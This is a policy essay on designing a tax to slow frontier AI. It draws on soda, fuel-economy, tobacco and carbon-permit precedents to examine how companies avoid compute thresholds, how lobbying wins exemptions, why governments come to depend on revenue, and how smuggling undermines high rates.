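Britain announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Producers and importers pay by the litre. Brogaard and Vyas (2026), in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, give these rates for March 2026:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre |
|---|---|
| Under 5 g | Nothing |
| 5 g to under 8 g | 19.4p |
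| 8 g or more | 25.9p |

The UK government wanted soft drink companies to avoid its levy by changing their recipes. Its *Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* described the levy as a strong incentive for reformulation, and companies had two years to act before the first bill. The Treasury said more than half of manufacturers had cut sugar by the day the levy began. First-year receipts were £240 million instead of the £520 million originally forecast, which would have been a failure if the tax had been meant to raise money.

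The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) gives several measures of the change. Before the government announced the levy, 51.7% of the soft drinks on supermarket websites contained more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019, ten months after the levy began, 17.9% did. Between 2015 and 2018, the average sugar content of soft drinks fell from 4.4 g to 2.9 g per 100 ml, and the total sugar sold in them fell by 30%. Together, those figures imply that people bought about 6% more soft drinks. By 2024, average sugar in the drinks covered by the levy was 47% below its 2015 level.

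Some companies had started cutting sugar before 2016, so the levy can't explain all of this. Brogaard and Vyas cite an estimate that the levy reduced purchases by 18 calories per person per day, nearly 80% of it through new recipes and the rest through customers switching drinks.

Recipes also bunched just below the threshold. Drinks with 4.5 g to 5 g of sugar per 100 ml made up 2% of the litres sold before the levy and 10% afterwards. ICAEW's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), a submission from the accountants' professional body, points out that a company has no further reason to remove sugar once its drink is just below the threshold.

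In November 2025 the government decided to lower the threshold to 4.5 g from 1 January 2028, having first proposed 4 g. It will also end the exemptions for milk-based drinks and plant-based substitutes with added sugar. It expects companies to reformulate drinks that account for 65% of the soft drink sales the change would otherwise bring into the tax. But a drink with 4.9 g of sugar needs to lose only about a tenth of it to avoid the tax again. Brogaard and Vyas estimate that the new rules will cut purchases by 0.3 calories per person per day, a sixtieth of the original effect.

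Their simulation also suggests that reformulation can make a tax less effective. With moderate switching between drinks, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.06% if no company changes its recipes, but by only 1.14% if companies reformulate drinks that make up 65% of the newly taxed sales. A drink reformulated to fall just below the tax threshold keeps its old price, so its buyers have no new reason to choose a diet version.

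### Spoilers, heavier cars and pipe tobacco

The US Gas Guzzler Tax charges makers of inefficient cars in steps. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. The higher rating cuts the tax by $900 but saves only about 6 gallons of petrol a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles.

Sallee and Slemrod found that, by their fuel-economy ratings, 150 models of taxed cars from 1991 to 2009 had just reached a lower tax step and 99 had just missed one. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Light trucks and untaxed cars didn't show this pattern. A manufacturer can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon late in a car's development by adding a spoiler, using slicker lubricants or reprogramming the gears. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at certain speeds, apparently to lower the tax, and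 owners can buy kits advertised as disabling the feature.

Japan's fuel economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, in steps, so manufacturers could comply by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that manufacturers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra danger at roughly $1 billion a year. The weight allowance spread the cost of compliance more evenly between manufacturers, but Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that a single target with tradable credits would have done this better.

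American tobacco companies hardly had to change their product at all. In April 2009 Congress raised the tax on roll-your-own tobacco to $24.78 a pound, but the tax on pipe tobacco to only $2.83. The law distinguishes the two by appearance, type, packaging and labelling, and sets no physical test. According to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, monthly sales moved like this:

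| Product | January 2009 | September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | About 2 million lb | 315,000 lb |
| Pipe tobacco | About 240,000 lb | Over 3 million lb |
| Small cigars | About 430 million | 60 million |
| Large cigars | 411 million | Over 1 billion |

Smokers were using pipe tobacco to make cigarettes, and some shops had machines that could turn loose tobacco into a carton of cigarettes in under ten minutes. Cigar makers could also reduce their tax by making heavier cigars. A cigar counts as large if a thousand of them weigh more than 3 pounds, and a cheap large cigar can be taxed less than a small one.

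Congress has known about the problem since at least 2012 and had not fixed it by July 2025. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) reports that roll-your-own tobacco's share of the combined market with pipe tobacco fell from 78% in 2008 to 5% in 2024. GAO (2019) estimated that the shifts in loose tobacco and cigars cost the government $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018.

### The compute lines already in law

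Several AI laws already set thresholds that a levy could use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

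None of these laws is a tax, but their thresholds work as notches because crossing one brings a whole set of duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A levy would make the jump much larger. If compute costs $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million. A 300% levy on the whole run would add $300 million as soon as the run crossed the threshold, so a developer could afford to spend a lot to stay just below it.

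### Ways around a training-compute line

A company could avoid a compute threshold by having one subsidiary train a model up to the line and another continue from there. The finished model would be the same, but the measured compute would be lower. California's law prevents the simplest version of this by adding later training to the original run. Chains of unrelated companies are harder to catch. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a levy copied this rule and judged each modification separately, three companies could each add 30% to the compute used so far and more than double the total without triggering it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero warns that annual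 limits on each company's R&D compute would also encourage splitting, so the government would need to add up the compute of related companies.

**Distilling from a larger model.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with 10²⁶. If the developer has paid the levy on the teacher, the student mostly makes an existing capability more widely available, which increases the risk of misuse but doesn't advance the frontier. If the teacher belongs to an untaxed company, the levy covers neither model.

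Lawmakers have tried to deal with this. The preamble to the AI Act counts the compute used to make synthetic training data, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Calero would go further and count all compute and paid model access that a company controls if the outputs help its R&D.

A levy on the main training run alone would push developers to move more compute into later training, and the resulting model could be just as dangerous. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and AI agents has come from reinforcement learning after the main run, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The AI Act and California's law both count later training, but someone still has to decide when the count stops. A model updated every month for a year could be treated as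 one model with a growing total or as a dozen separate models.

**Moving compute to inference.** Inference means running a finished model, and many models give better answers if they work on a question for longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, for some tasks, developers could cut training compute roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. Training a model could then take 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, with little loss of ability on those tasks. The higher cost per answer might deter some people who would misuse the model. It would be a smaller obstacle to a laboratory using the model for its own research, so moving compute to inference does little to reduce the risk at the frontier.

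A developer could also stay below the threshold by settling for a weaker model, which would lower the risk, but the other ways of staying below it sacrifice less capability.

### Are developers already staying below the lines?

There is no good public evidence that AI developers hold their models just under the legal thresholds. GPT-5's smaller training compute is not good evidence of avoidance, because OpenAI released the model before California passed its law and had a commercial reason to put more effort into later training.

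The lack of evidence for bunching doesn't mean much, because bunching would be very hard to detect. Sallee and Slemrod had fuel-economy ratings for 1,221 taxed cars, accurate to a tenth of a mile per gallon. But few AI developers publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so nobody could reliably tell a model at 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10²⁶. Complying with the existing duties also costs little compared with a frontier training run, so developers have little reason to avoid them.

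Chips provide much clearer evidence. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip limited to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on the H800, which Nvidia had modified in the same way. The US government tightened its rules to cover both chips in October 2023. That took it about a year, which is less time than many governments need to amend a tax law.

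### Testing a base before using it

A government can test any proposed base by listing the cheapest ways to lower the bill and asking which of them would slow capability. Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million a year on research compute and a 25% levy adds $100 million. It has three ways to cut its taxed compute by a fifth:

| Response | Saving, including tax | Cost to the laboratory | Effect on research |
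|---|---|---|---|
| Record a fifth of the research as customer service | $20 million | $1 million in legal and accounting work | None |
| Hire engineers to get the same results from less compute | $100 million | $90 million in salaries | None |
| Cancel a fifth of the experiments | $100 million | $150 million in lost research value | Slower |

The laboratory would gain from the first two responses and lose from the third. Cancelling experiments would be profitable only if the levy rose above 87.5%. A higher rate would also make falsifying records more profitable, so raising it without checking the records could lead to more relabelling and little slowdown.

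Applying the same test to other bases shows how much the choice matters:

| Base | Likely cheapest response | Does it slow capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Move compute to later training or inference | Hardly |
| Electricity used | Buy more efficient chips and cooling | No |
| Power capacity reserved | Run the data centre more steadily | No |
| Hours of chip use | Replace old chips with faster ones | No |
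| All R&D compute, in FLOP | Relabel research, if the tax office can't check | No, but checks could block it |

Faivre and Cen make the same distinction between taxing electricity use, which rewards efficiency, and taxing reserved capacity, which rewards predictable demand.

R&D compute does best in this test because auditors can look for the easiest way to evade it. Calero suggests subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. If its chips performed 100 units of computation in a year and 60 went to customers' requests, it should have declared about 40 units of R&D. He concedes that a dishonest company could still inflate the customer figure, so he proposes a separate cap on individual training runs, since a single enormous run is harder to disguise.

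## Defending the levy against exemptions and dependence on its revenue

Lawmakers can ruin a well-designed levy without repealing it, either by exempting the companies that complain most or by coming to rely on the revenue and no longer wanting the taxed activity to shrink. Carbon and tobacco policies have suffered from both problems. An AI levy would have very few payers, all of them rich, and governments already give the industry tax breaks that encourage the activity the levy would discourage.

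### Why a few payers can outlobby the public

Suppose an exemption from an AI levy would save six companies $200 million each, and the government would recover the $1.2 billion by charging 130 million households about $9 each. One company could spend $50 million lobbying for the exemption alone and, if it succeeded, still gain $150 million. A household that spent an afternoon writing to its representative would probably lose more than $9 worth of time.

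The economist Mancur Olson explained this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a small group each have enough at stake to act, but in a large group everyone can leave the work to others, so often nobody does it. The benefits of slowing frontier AI would be spread even more thinly than $9 a household, because many of the people who would gain live in other countries.

Soft drink companies used this advantage in California. In 2018 they spent about $7 million promoting a ballot measure that would have made it harder for cities to raise any local tax, including taxes that pay for police and firefighters. The legislature then banned new local soda taxes until 2031, and the companies withdrew their measure. Four cities kept their existing soda taxes. The ban has since weakened, because a court struck down its main penalty in 2023 and voters in Santa Cruz approved a new soda tax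 in 2024.

The best attempt to measure the effect of lobbying concerns the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have created a permit market for most American emissions. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. The House passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

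Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated how much the bill would have changed the value of each listed company, and compared those estimates with lobbying records. They found that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports their estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued the expected harm from that drop at $60 billion.

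These numbers come from a model of a single bill. Meng and Rode had records only for listed companies, which did about 86% of the spending. McMahon points out in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that they also couldn't rule out the influence of other events, such as the rise of the Tea Party and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy. The finding that losers lobby more effectively is more useful for an AI levy than the exact percentages, because a levy on frontier developers would create a few obvious losers and no obvious corporate winners.

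Meng and Rode also concluded that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies could make such a bill more likely to pass, according to emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some compensation may therefore be necessary to get a levy passed at all. The form of that compensation determines how much it reduces the levy's effectiveness.

### A lower rate is not the same as a free permit

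In 1993 Sweden's standard carbon tax was SEK 320 a tonne, but manufacturers paid SEK 80. If manufacturers had produced half of the taxed emissions, the average rate would have been SEK 200, although politicians could still have quoted SEK 320.

The gap between the standard rate and the rate for industry later grew. Between 2000 and 2004, Sweden raised the standard rate from about SEK 370 to SEK 910 but cut the portion that industry paid from 50% to 21%, so the rate for manufacturers rose only from about SEK 185 to SEK 191. Sweden abolished the discount in 2018 for manufacturers outside the EU permit market. A government can therefore withdraw this kind of concession, but it took Sweden 25 years.

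Free permits can cost the government just as much, but they preserve more of the incentive. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year and could cut 10,000 tonnes at a cost of €50 each. The carbon price is €80. The government could charge the factory in full, give it permits for 80,000 tonnes, or cut its rate by 80%:

| Treatment | Bill before the cut | Bill after the cut | Gain from cutting, after its €0.5 million cost |
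|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | €8 million | €7.2 million | €0.3 million |
| Free permits for 80,000 tonnes | €1.6 million | €0.8 million | €0.3 million |
| Rate reduced to €16 a tonne | €1.6 million | €1.44 million | A loss of €0.34 million |

The free permits and the reduced rate are equally generous. But a factory with free permits can sell any it doesn't use, so it still gains €80 for each tonne of emissions it avoids. Under the reduced rate, avoiding a tonne saves it only €16, so it makes no cuts. A complete exemption would give it no incentive to cut emissions.

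This holds only if the factory can't get more permits by polluting more. If the government bases next year's permits on this year's emissions, a company that cuts its emissions gets fewer permits later. Free permits can also keep a plant open. Under the EU rules that applied from 2013, a plant lost half of its free permits if its output fell by half or more, and all of them if output fell by 90%, so its owner had a reason to keep output just above half the old level.

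### Who received free permits in Europe

The EU has given industrial plants free permits since its carbon market opened in 2005. At first, national governments based the number of free permits mostly on past emissions. The EU planned to make companies buy many more of their permits starting in 2013. It would set a benchmark for each product based on the cleanest 10% of plants making it, and give each plant 80% of its benchmark amount for free in 2013, falling to 30% in 2020.

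Energy-intensive industries persuaded EU lawmakers that this would drive production abroad. Lawmakers therefore let sectors judged to be at risk keep 100% of the benchmark for free. The test for relocation risk used two ratios:

- **Carbon intensity:** the cost of permits at €30 a tonne, including their effect on electricity bills, divided by the value the sector added to its inputs.
- **Trade intensity:** the sector's exports plus imports, as a share of its total market.

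A sector qualified if its carbon intensity exceeded 5% and its trade intensity exceeded 10%, or if either exceeded 30%. A sector that traded heavily could therefore qualify even if carbon was a trivial part of its costs.

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, found that most of the qualifying sectors fell into that group. Only about 15% of the emissions from the manufacturers they studied came from sectors that failed the test. To see whether the test identified the right companies, they telephoned managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries in 2009. They asked whether carbon pricing would force the company to move production or close, and scored each answer from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure) without telling the managers about the scoring.

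Companies in the permit market had an average vulnerability score of 2.1, where 3 meant moving at least a tenth of production or jobs. The most vulnerable industries included glass, cement, iron and steel. Carbon intensity predicted a sector's vulnerability well, but trade intensity did not. A company may export a lot because it depends on local skills or suppliers, which makes it less likely to leave.

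Interviewers then asked what would happen if the company got free permits for 80% of its emissions. Martin and colleagues used the difference between the two answers to estimate how much each permit reduced the chance of relocation. Free permits do the most good at companies they would persuade to stay, especially those with many jobs or high emissions. They do little good at companies that would leave even with the permits or stay without them.

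Under its rules for 2013 onwards, the EU gave away permits for 52.3% of emissions. Martin and colleagues calculated that it could have kept the risk to jobs the same by giving away permits for 1.6% of emissions, if it had directed them to the right companies. It would have had to give away permits for 13% to keep the risk of emissions moving abroad the same. After allowing for sampling error, the upper estimates were 7% for jobs and 22% for emissions moving abroad.

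A real government couldn't have achieved those savings in full, because it can't see how likely each company is to leave, and managers who know that permits depend on their answers will exaggerate. But Martin and colleagues found that simple rules based only on a company's employment and emissions would still have reduced the risk substantially. Giving free permits to trade-intensive sectors only if they were also at least moderately carbon-intensive would have earned governments about €3 billion more a year from permit sales.

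### A phase-out that keeps moving

The EU has since shortened its list of protected sectors, but the list still covers most industrial emissions in its carbon market. Enerdata reports that 177 sectors were eligible between 2015 and 2020. The European Commission's list for 2021 to 2030 has 63, which produce about 94% of those emissions.

The EU was due to replace free permits for steel, cement and some other sectors with a carbon charge on imports by 2034. On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2038, after pressure from industry and countries including Italy and Poland, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). The EU had first planned to make selling permits the normal practice from 2013, so under this proposal some companies would still receive free permits 25 years later.

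The Commission wants companies to invest in cleaner production in return for free permits. From 2031, each company would have to invest at least as much as its permits were worth over a five-year period. It would get 80% of the permits after submitting an approved plan and the rest once officials had verified the investment and a significant fall in emissions.

A company with permits worth €100 million could therefore receive €80 million and then fail to invest. Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) points out that the proposal has no way to recover that money unless the company moves production outside the EU. A company that stayed would lose only the last €20 million, possibly as late as 2037.

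Even these conditions may not survive the EU's negotiations over the final text, which are due to take up much of 2027. Ten countries opposed parts of the Commission's plans, including the conditions on free permits. In *EU ETS amendments*, written for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) reports that the European Parliament's lead negotiator also proposed more free permits in September. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise from November with concessions on free permits and international carbon credits.

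An AI levy could copy the better feature of free permits by giving each developer a fixed untaxed allowance of compute and charging the full rate above it. But this works less well if a developer's budget limits how much compute it buys. Suppose a laboratory has $5 billion to spend and compute costs $50 million a unit, so it buys 100 units. A 100% levy would cut that to 50. If the first 80 units were untaxed, the laboratory could buy them for $4 billion and spend the other $1 billion on 10 more at the taxed price, for a total of 90. The next unit costs the same with or without the allowance, but the allowance reverses four-fifths of the levy's reduction in compute.

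### Tax breaks for the activity a levy would discourage

Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for data centres when it began taxing their electricity. It is one of 38 states that offer data-centre tax incentives, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2026). In 37 of those states, the main incentive is a sales-tax exemption for equipment such as chips, servers and cooling systems, according to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*.

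The cost of these exemptions has no natural limit, because it rises with every chip a company buys. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas raised its estimate of the annual cost from $150 million to more than $1 billion. Georgia raised its estimate for 2026 by 664% to $2.5 billion, according to a report by the campaign group Good Jobs First, quoted in AutoInformed. In Louisiana, Meta will receive an estimated $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single data centre. The national total is unknown, partly because many states don't disclose how much tax revenue they forgo, according to News From The States.

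People disagree about whether a sales-tax exemption counts as a subsidy. *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025) defends exemptions for business equipment as normal tax policy, since a sales tax is supposed to fall on consumers. If equipment were also taxed, businesses would pass that tax on in the price of their products, and customers could then pay sales tax on the higher price. Many states exempt factory machinery for the same reason.

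That is a reasonable argument about sales taxes, but it doesn't help a government that wants to make compute more expensive. Suppose a state with a 6% sales tax exempts data centres and then adds a 2% levy on AI chips. A frontier laboratory's data centre would pay a lower rate on its chips than an accountancy firm pays on its laptops. Ending the exemption would raise the price of the chips by more than the new levy does.

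Federal tax law also favours investment in AI. In 2025 Congress permanently restored 100% bonus depreciation, which covers chips and servers. It also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. Ramzanali cites a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Much of that was unrelated to frontier AI, but the total is 125 times the most Virginia can keep from its electricity tax in a year.

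Besides the Senate proposals to deny data centres bonus depreciation, several states have begun to cut back their tax breaks. AP (2026) reports that in 2025 Minnesota ended its sales-tax exemption for electricity used by the largest data centres. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker called for a two-year pause in tax breaks, and in Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs said she wanted to abolish the state's exemption. According to Thomson Reuters, a new Maine law denies some incentives to data centres that open on or after 1 August 2026, and Washington State has narrowed its exemption.

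Other attempts to pause or end data-centre tax exemptions have failed. Georgia's legislature voted for a two-year pause, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it in 2024. In Virginia, 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in the state Senate voted to end the exemption, but the House refused. The industry usually argues that companies need stable rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told E&E News that changing them midstream creates "significant uncertainty". Construction unions have also lobbied to keep the exemptions because their members build the data centres.

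The effect on frontier AI would be modest even if every state ended its exemption. If compute became 6% more expensive and the elasticity were −0.8, a developer whose compute triples every year would be delayed by about 15 days, roughly ten times the delay from Virginia's electricity tax. Ending the exemptions would also stop states from subsidizing the activity they were trying to slow.

### Easy to collect from, hard to tax

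An AI levy would be simple to run in one respect, because perhaps half a dozen large companies would pay it instead of millions of drivers or smokers, and a tax office could assign a team of auditors to each. But being so few also makes these companies unusually able to resist the levy.

Keeping a tax break can cost very little compared with its value. The Data Center Coalition donated more than $400,000 in Virginia between 2024 and 2026, and a group it set up spent at least $700,000 on digital advertising in one year, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. Together, that is about $1.1 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what the state's tax exemption for data centers saves the industry in a year.

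AI companies and their investors spent far more on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to its own political groups for state races. A developer that kept buying $5 billion of compute under a 300% levy would owe $15 billion in tax, and $125 million is less than 1% of that.

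The companies don't always want the same thing, so they may not act as one group. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Support for safeguards doesn't imply support for a heavy tax, but a company might back a levy designed to cost its rivals more. Google, for example, would have less reason to oppose a tax on data centres' sales than laboratories that rent their compute.

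Political spending also has less influence when the public is paying attention. Voters backed limits on data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures decided in November 2026, despite the industry's spending. Lobbying is likely to be more effective when lawmakers settle details that few voters follow, such as what counts as R&D compute. An exemption for safety research or national security could sound sensible and still remove a large part of the tax base.

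Having few payers probably makes a low levy easier to enact and maintain, and a high one harder. Developers may accept a 3% tax to avoid something worse, but a 300% tax would cost them billions of dollars, which gives them a strong reason to fight it. Ease of collection helps only after a law has passed, while lobbying starts earlier and continues every time lawmakers reconsider the rate.

### The rate that raises the most money

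A government can also weaken the levy because it likes the revenue. Suppose developers buy 100 units of compute when there is no tax, and each $1 million of tax per unit cuts their purchases by 4 units:

| Tax per unit | Units bought | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 80 | $400 million |
| $12.5 million | 50 | $625 million |
| $20 million | 20 | $400 million |

Revenue peaks at a tax of $12.5 million per unit. Above that rate, revenue falls because developers buy so many fewer units that the higher tax on each one doesn't make up for the loss. The lowest and highest rates in the table raise the same amount, but developers use four times as much compute at the lowest rate.

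To cut compute by two-thirds, the government needs a tax of about $16.7 million per unit, which raises about $556 million a year. A finance minister could raise $69 million more a year by lowering the tax to $12.5 million, but developers would then buy 50% more compute. Seeking revenue can also push the tax too high. If each unit does only $5 million of harm, the rate that raises the most money is far above the $5 million that Pigou's reasoning would justify.

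If developers respond weakly to price, revenue may keep rising with the tax rate up to the highest rate a government would consider. The treasury and people who want a slowdown could then both favour a higher tax, but they would still disagree about other ways to slow AI. If a levy raised $2 billion this year and the budget assumed that compute would triple, the treasury would expect $6 billion next year. It would be $4 billion short if a regulator stopped compute from growing for that year.

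### States that borrowed against smoking

American states put themselves in a similar position with tobacco. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states and agreed to pay them about $206 billion over the first 25 years. The payments continue as long as the companies sell cigarettes, and they shrink when national sales fall.

Many states and counties wanted the money sooner, so they sold bonds and promised investors the future payments. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica counted about $36 billion of these bonds outstanding. The riskiest kind paid investors nothing for decades and then a lump sum at the end. State and local governments had raised about $3 billion from them and promised to repay $64 billion. Smoking then fell faster than many bond forecasts had assumed, which hurt investors even though it improved public health.

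The bonds did not always increase a state's stake in smoking. A state that sold its future tobacco payments outright passed much of the risk to investors. But California and New York, among others, kept part of the risk by agreeing to support some of their bonds with other state money if the payments fell short.

The settlement had already given states a reason to protect the cigarette companies. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did.

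States kept trying to reduce smoking after the 1998 settlement, and most have since raised cigarette taxes, often more than once. Each state's settlement payment depends on national sales, so if a small state cut its own smoking sharply, its payment would barely fall. States were much less willing to spend the money on prevention. In the 2024 fiscal year, they expected about $26 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and budgeted about 3% of it for programmes to prevent smoking or help people quit.

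Indonesia's treasury depends even more directly on tobacco. Cigarette duty brought in about 217 trillion rupiah in 2024, nearly a tenth of the country's tax revenue. The government raised the duty substantially in several years up to 2024, as a treasury in need of money would, but left it unchanged for 2025 and 2026. The finance minister defended the 2026 freeze partly as a way to protect jobs in the industry. Revenue and jobs can both make a government reluctant to see smoking fall quickly, and their effects are hard to separate.

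Governments don't necessarily defend a policy that brings them revenue. The EU's sales of carbon permits have raised €260 billion since 2013, and Reuters reports that some governments use the money to fill gaps in their budgets. Italy and Poland receive part of this revenue, but both complain that the carbon market damages their industries.

### Who would want AI to keep growing?

Some proposals would reserve the revenue from an AI levy for a particular purpose. H.R. 10044, for example, would spend it on jobs in areas such as child care and housing. Earmarking can protect a levy because the people who benefit from the spending will oppose repeal. This may have helped protect Washington State's carbon market.

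But people who depend on the levy's revenue would also have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Suppose an AI levy raises $5 billion a year and pays 100,000 child-care workers $50,000 each. If compute falls by half at the same tax rate, the levy can pay only 50,000 of them. The workers, their employers and the parents who rely on them would have a common interest in AI growth, and they would be easier to organise than the general public. A programme that relied entirely on the first revenue forecast for Britain's drinks levy would have lost more than half of its money because the levy succeeded in getting manufacturers to cut sugar.

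A cash dividend would spread the benefit more thinly. A levy would have to raise $34 billion to pay $100 to each of about 340 million Americans. A payment of that size is probably too small to make most voters care how fast AI advances, though a larger one might. If payments rose with AI companies' sales, or if the public owned shares in the companies, voters would gain directly from faster growth.

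Alaska offers a partial solution. It saves part of its oil revenue in a fund, invests the money widely and pays residents a yearly dividend that depends mostly on the fund's earnings. A bad year for oil production therefore has little immediate effect on the dividend. A government could do the same with revenue from an AI levy, or spend it on one-off projects such as upgrades to the electricity grid. It could also fund child care from general taxes, so that the child care budget doesn't change with the levy's receipts. These choices would give the levy fewer devoted supporters, so a government may have to accept some dependence to get the law passed.

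### Warning signs in the text of a levy

Several common clauses suggest that a levy is meant to raise money without slowing anything, or that it may not last:

| Clause | Why it is a warning sign | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on total receipts | Once the industry reaches the cap, further growth adds nothing to its total bill | The cap is far above any likely receipts |
| An expiry date | Companies can wait, or delay purchases until the tax ends | Lawmakers want to test a design before making it permanent |
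| Refunds in proportion to tax paid | They lower the effective rate on every unit | Refunds don't depend on how much the company uses or pays |
| A lower rate for large users | The companies nearest the frontier pay least per unit | Hard to justify in a levy meant to slow them |
| Spending plans that assume the base will grow | The levy's success creates a hole in the budget | Another source of money covers the shortfall |

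Virginia's electricity tax has the first three. A government can come to depend on a tax's revenue before it collects any. During Virginia's budget dispute, Senator Louise Lucas asked which items the state should drop if it kept the sales-tax exemption, such as teachers' raises, transit support or child care.

A finance ministry can check whether the government depends on the levy's revenue by publishing two revenue forecasts, one in which AI keeps growing as expected and one in which the levy achieves its target. If the government couldn't pay for its promises under the second forecast, it would have a financial reason to want the levy to fail.

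## Enforcing the rate against smuggling

A levy doesn't slow consumption if people can buy the taxed product without paying it. Australia has some of the highest tobacco taxes in the world, and its officials estimate that smugglers supply at least half of the tobacco sold there. Britain also taxes cigarettes heavily, but its officials put the illicit share at 12%. How high a rate a government can set seems to depend largely on how well it enforces the tax.

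### When smuggling pays

A smuggler saves the tax only on goods that get through. Smuggling is profitable when:

(1 − chance of seizure) × tax saved > extra cost of smuggling + chance of seizure × (cost of the goods + penalty)

From September 2025, Australia charged duty of about A$1.50 a cigarette, or A$300 for a carton of 200, according to the official *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025). Suppose a smuggler buys a carton abroad for A$20 and spends A$10 bringing it in and hiding it. If customs officers seize one carton in three and the courts impose no penalty, the smuggler's expected tax saving is A$200. The expected costs are about A$17, which covers the A$10 and a one-in-three chance of losing the A$20 carton.

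Seizing one in three is realistic. Australian authorities seized a record 2,244 tonnes of illicit tobacco in 2024–25, and the commissioner estimates that another 3,900 to 6,000 tonnes reached smokers, so the authorities caught between 27% and 37% of the total.

Penalties added very little. Fines for illicit tobacco and vapes came to A$27.6 million, or about A$2 for each carton of cigarettes seized. Agencies also laid 98 charges, and courts can confiscate smugglers' assets. But the commissioner says gangs face weaker penalties for tobacco than for drugs.

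With the same A$30 of costs, this is the share of cartons that officials would have to seize to make smuggling unprofitable:

| Duty per carton | Penalty per seized carton | Share officials must seize |
|---|---|---|
| A$300 | None | 91% |
| A$300 | A$1,000 | 22% |
| A$60 | None | 63% |
| A$60 | A$1,000 | 5% |

In practice smugglers pass most of the saving on to their customers. Legal packs in Australia cost more than A$50 and illegal ones A$10 to A$20, according to HeadTopics' *Federal data shows Australia's illicit tobacco market may be shrinking*. At A$15 a pack, a carton of ten packs sells for A$150. If two cartons in three get through, the smuggler takes in A$100 for every A$30 spent.

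### Canada cut its tax

*Estimating Price Elasticities When There is Smuggling* (Gruber, Sen and Stabile, 2002) studied Canada, where the government gave in to cigarette smuggling. Cigarette taxes rose from an average of C$1.90 a pack in 1989 to C$3.50 in 1993. Manufacturers legally exported cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers brought them back, often through Native reserves that straddle the border. Exports grew from less than 1.5% of legal sales to about half, and at the peak smuggled cigarettes made up roughly a third of Canadian consumption.

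Taxes rose by similar amounts across the country, but smuggling was much easier in five eastern provinces. Between 1990 and 1993 legal sales fell by 40% in those provinces and by 25% in the others. Gruber and colleagues attribute the difference, about 4.6 billion cigarettes a year, to smuggling. Exports had risen by 5.3 billion a year, so two separate methods produce similar estimates.

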